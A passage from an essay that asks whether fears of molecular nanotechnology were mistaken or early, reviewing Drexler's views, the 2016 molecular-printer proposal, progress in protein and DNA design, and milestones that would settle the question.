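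The tournament also made it possible to test whether better forecasters worry more about extinction. So far, accuracy on the short-term questions has had almost no correlation with forecasters' estimates of long-term risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

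## Whether the nanotechnology worry was mistaken or early

In 2026 nobody can say for certain whether the machines that people feared from nanotechnology are impossible or will only arrive later than expected. If they are impossible, the people who feared them were wrong about the danger as well as the date.

Drexler (2024) thinks the worry about nanotechnology was early. In *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, the 31 March issue of his newsletter, he argued that deep learning had removed an obstacle that had held the field back for forty years.

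The obstacle was protein design. In 1981 Drexler proposed designed proteins as the first step towards machines that position reactive molecules with atomic precision. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. For decades researchers found it very hard to choose a sequence of amino acids that would fold into the shape they wanted. Now AlphaFold, an AI program, predicts shapes from sequences, and generative models propose new proteins.

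Drexler wrote that the chain of developments leading to assemblers remained long, and would run from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. He expected that design would again be the bottleneck and that AI would again determine the pace of progress.

He also told readers that they could ignore all this for most practical purposes, because more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar effects, so "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary". He has since retitled the article *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, and in it he now calls the subject an important heads-up but not a key argument "for now". The person most responsible for the idea of molecular nanotechnology still believes it will work but considers AI more important.

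### A printer made of molecules

The most specific plan for an early stage of this route is for a molecular 3D printer, and it dates from a 2016 workshop that the US Department of Energy helped to fund. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016) describes the plan. Folded DNA can form frameworks about 100 nanometres across, which is large enough for such a device. A moving part would travel in small steps, each triggered by an outside signal. It would either hold a building block against a chosen spot or activate that spot so that a block drifting past would stick there. Each block would be about a nanometre across and contain a few hundred atoms.

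Chemists already make complicated objects by self-assembly, but the parts must then carry the information about where they go. The printer would get that information from its instructions, so the blocks could be simpler and the same block could be used in many places. The printers themselves would self-assemble, and a few milligrams of components would produce roughly a trillion of them, all following the same signals.

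Later generations would need stiffer blocks. Christian Schafmeister, a chemist at Temple University, makes candidates called spiroligomers. Their neighbouring rings share atoms, so no part can twist relative to another, and they hold their shape without having to fold. Schafmeister had trouble getting funding for some of this work, even though he could offer the blocks as industrial catalysts.

Marblestone estimated that about $50 million over five years would bring substantial progress on a printer. Drexler's estimate for a prototype works out at $30 million to $100 million. Most participants concluded that chemists could probably use more conventional means to make anything useful that the first printer could make. But by the second day they agreed that a working printer would cause strong excitement as a milestone in itself. A director at the Department of Energy suggested that a prototype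 could probably get funding whatever its practical use, but ten years later nobody seems to have built one.

### What proteins and DNA can do now

In *Protein engineering*, a survey by dozens of specialists, Ai, Arnold and colleagues (2026) judge that their field is entering a "golden age". As *De novo protein design* explains, a designer now typically uses one program to generate a backbone, a second to choose amino acids that should fold into it, and a third to check the result. Previously, computation supplied a starting point, and most of the improvement came from long rounds of laboratory selection. According to *An improved model for prediction of de novo designed proteins*, 10% or more of the proteins designed to bind certain targets can work when tested. At a 10% success rate, a batch of thirty designs has about a 96% chance of including one that works.

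DNA structures have also grown. In DNA origami, introduced in 2006, more than 200 short strands pin one long strand into a planned shape. *Molecular Origami* reports assemblies of up to several tens of microns, hundreds of times the width of the printer's framework. Researchers have also built rotating DNA machines, and *Assembly–Energetics–Control (AEC) Design Framework for Rotary DNA Nanomachines* lists several ways to drive them, including ion gradients and enzymes.

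The closest thing to the printer's moving part may be Tumbleweed, a three-legged protein. *Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (Nilsson, Robertson and colleagues, July 2026) describes how it moves. Each foot grips a different kind of site on a strand of DNA, but only while a particular small molecule is in the surrounding liquid. The experimenters changed the liquid every seven seconds, so one foot let go and another took hold 16 nanometres further on. Individual walkers took up to 11 steps, back and forth along a short track.

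An operator can now steer a protein machine, which is part of what the 2016 plan required. But Tumbleweed carried nothing, and its stride is about sixteen times the printer's intended resolution. The tracked foot was on the correct site only about 65% of the time and on the wrong one the rest of the time. If a printer needed ten placements in a row, each with a 65% chance of being correct, about one attempt in 75 would succeed.

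Tumbleweed also fits poorly with Drexler's claim about AI. The team built it by joining existing proteins, none of them motors, because designing a protein with the movements a motor needs is still difficult, and they used AlphaFold to model the finished shape. Deep learning has helped far more with protein shapes than with protein movement. Ai and colleagues likewise treat programmable nanomachines as a future technology, and say designers often don't know why one enzyme works and a close variant fails.

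### From soft machines to hard ones

The biggest undemonstrated step is the move from soft machines to stiff ones, which Richard Jones doubted. The printer would place blocks to within about a nanometre, but Drexler's later machines would have to bring reactive molecules together to within about a tenth of that. A part's average squared jitter is inversely proportional to its stiffness, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the stiffness. At room temperature, keeping the typical jitter to one nanometre requires a stiffness of about 0.004 newtons per metre. Keeping it to a tenth of a nanometre requires about 0.4, and reliable work would need more because the jitter often exceeds its typical size.

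A soft printer would not have to be that stiff itself, but it would have to build a product that was, and the product would have to work as a tool. Nobody appears to have shown a protein or DNA device doing this. Drexler expects better design to solve the problem, but a program can't optimise a design for a step that nobody has worked out.

The Ottawa company avoids the problem by starting with hard silicon and a microscope. In 2016 Drexler knew of no promising approach of that kind. He objected that the reactions were unreliable, that a single irreversible mistake would ruin the object, and that large control equipment limits how many tools can work at once. Cowie and colleagues have since answered the reliability objection for a few reactions, but the other two objections still stand. With their first tool on bare silicon, Blue and colleagues could aim for a specific arrangement over only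 about five operations. With the redesigned tool, they removed about ten atoms in sequence.

Some extropians were delighted anyway. In *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, Clark (2026) told their mailing lists that he had wondered for years whether AI or nanotechnology would come first, and had found out about four years earlier that it was AI. He thought the carbon experiment proved the nanotechnology sceptics wrong. The experiment does answer Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection for these reactions, but most of Jones's doubts are about later steps.

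### Medicines or assemblers

A sceptic can accept every result in protein design and still argue that its products are biotechnology, not molecular nanotechnology. Ai and colleagues expect protein design to benefit medicine, diagnostics, plastic recycling and industrial chemistry. The word "nanorobot" has also changed its meaning, and *Advancements and challenges of nanorobots in surgical medicine* applies it to folded DNA that carries drugs to tumours.

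Drug companies would have wanted better proteins whether or not molecular factories with stiff parts are possible, so their success with proteins barely changes the odds that such factories can exist. If the factories are possible, that success only means they will arrive sooner.

Protein engineering is a decent precedent for Drexler's side. In the 1980s some people called it a "pipe-dream", or even "protein terrorism". It seemed reasonable then to think that designers would first have to work out the physics of folding, and that they might never manage it. Machine learning and large databases eventually let them design proteins without doing so. But protein engineers had products to sell in the meantime, and their enzymes were in washing powder by the late 1980s. It is less clear who would buy the second generation of Drexler's tools.

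### Porter's question

Mitchell Porter, a participant in online discussions of AI risk, has asked why Drexler's vision of the future faded when Yudkowsky's did not. He finds the arguments for both quite logical, so he disagrees with skeptics of all such visions, who say that Drexler's was never possible and Yudkowsky's will fade too. He suggests that Drexler's machines may be impossible, that too few of the right people were interested or funded, or that the work is hard and has not yet crossed some threshold. He points out that neural networks could not take off until the hardware existed.

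Protein design fits the threshold explanation, since thousands of capable people worked on it for decades and progress jumped when the data and programs were good enough. Neglect fits the microscope work better. Cowie and colleagues in Ottawa had money from the Canadian government and a banknote company, and they got carbon to stay where they put it. Moriarty's team, with far less money, had not reached that reaction on diamond. But Cowie's group also had a new kind of microscope and an easier surface, so money wasn't the only difference.

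Impossibility remains a live answer for the complete factory. Nothing built so far comes near to testing it.

Porter thinks diamond-like machines should be possible but doubts they would be much use inside living things. He thinks there is no need to worry about grey goo, mainly because the research has received so little money. If he is right, a large enough budget could make grey goo a concern again.

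### What each outcome would mean

If molecular factories made of stiff parts prove impossible, the early ranking was a mistake. Bostrom would have ranked an impossible danger above nuclear war, and Yudkowsky would have tried to hasten superintelligence to avoid a nanotechnology war that could not happen. Those who later dropped nanotechnology as a priority would have been right, although few of them had shown that it was impossible.

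If AI systems design the missing steps and factories arrive in, say, the 2040s, the concern would seem much more justified, though the predicted dates would still be wrong. Joy's date of 2020 and the 2015 date that *Wired* quoted from Drexler in 1995 have both passed. Arrival through AI would also support putting AI first, because the two technologies would have come in the order Bostrom wanted. It would weaken the case for Yudkowsky's plan from 2000, which was to hurry AI in order to outrun nanotechnology. If AI makes nanotechnology possible, hurrying AI also brings nanotechnology closer, and the plan relies on the hope that the AI will deal with it.

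Factories could also come from the microscope work with little help from AI, which would vindicate the people who listed nanotechnology as a separate risk. But working factories would confirm only the forecast that they could be built, not the fear of what states and malicious people would do with them.

Drexler's remark about ordinary advances suggests another possibility, that ordinary technology could create the same danger first. If robots and automated laboratories let a country multiply its weapons production quickly, the arms race that Phoenix and Treder feared could happen without assemblers.

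People who think the worry was early face an awkward choice about what to do now. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* weighs whether to work with Drexler's design software and tentatively leans against it, because persuading investors to take nanotechnology seriously would mean outlining a path to commercial products in the early 2030s, which might bring the technology before people could handle it. Someone asked in reply whether progress now would help humans more than it would help a superintelligence, which would work out the technology anyway.

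### What to watch for

Some events would separate these outcomes much better than others.

| Milestone | Position in 2026 | What reaching it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| A designed protein motor that runs without an operator changing the liquid | Tumbleweed still needs the operator | Better biotechnology, and little about factories |
| A molecular printer that makes different objects from the same blocks | A 2016 proposal | The first generation of tools works |
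| A soft device that builds a stiffer tool, which then builds something else | No known demonstration | Jones's gap can be crossed |
| Hundreds of microscope operations in a row, unsupervised and at room temperature | About ten, in extreme cold | A route that bypasses proteins |
| A machine that makes most of its own parts | Nothing close | The original fear is current again |

The step from soft to stiff is the most informative of the early ones, because it would be unlikely if Drexler were wrong. Someone might give stiff factories a 55% chance of being possible, and give this step a 30% chance of happening by 2035 if they are possible and 5% if they aren't. That person should raise the 55% to about 88% if the step happens by then, but lower it only to about 47% if it doesn't, because the step was unlikely by 2035 either way.

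The failure of a serious attempt would be much stronger evidence. If several well-funded laboratories tried, with design programs far better than today's, the chance of success in a world where factories are possible might be 80%. Failure would then lower the 55% estimate to about 20%. It would also count against Drexler's view that design is the bottleneck, particularly if the programs kept producing plausible stiff machines that nobody could make.

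The arms race worry depends mainly on whether the copying time turns out to be closer to Drexler's three hours or to several months.
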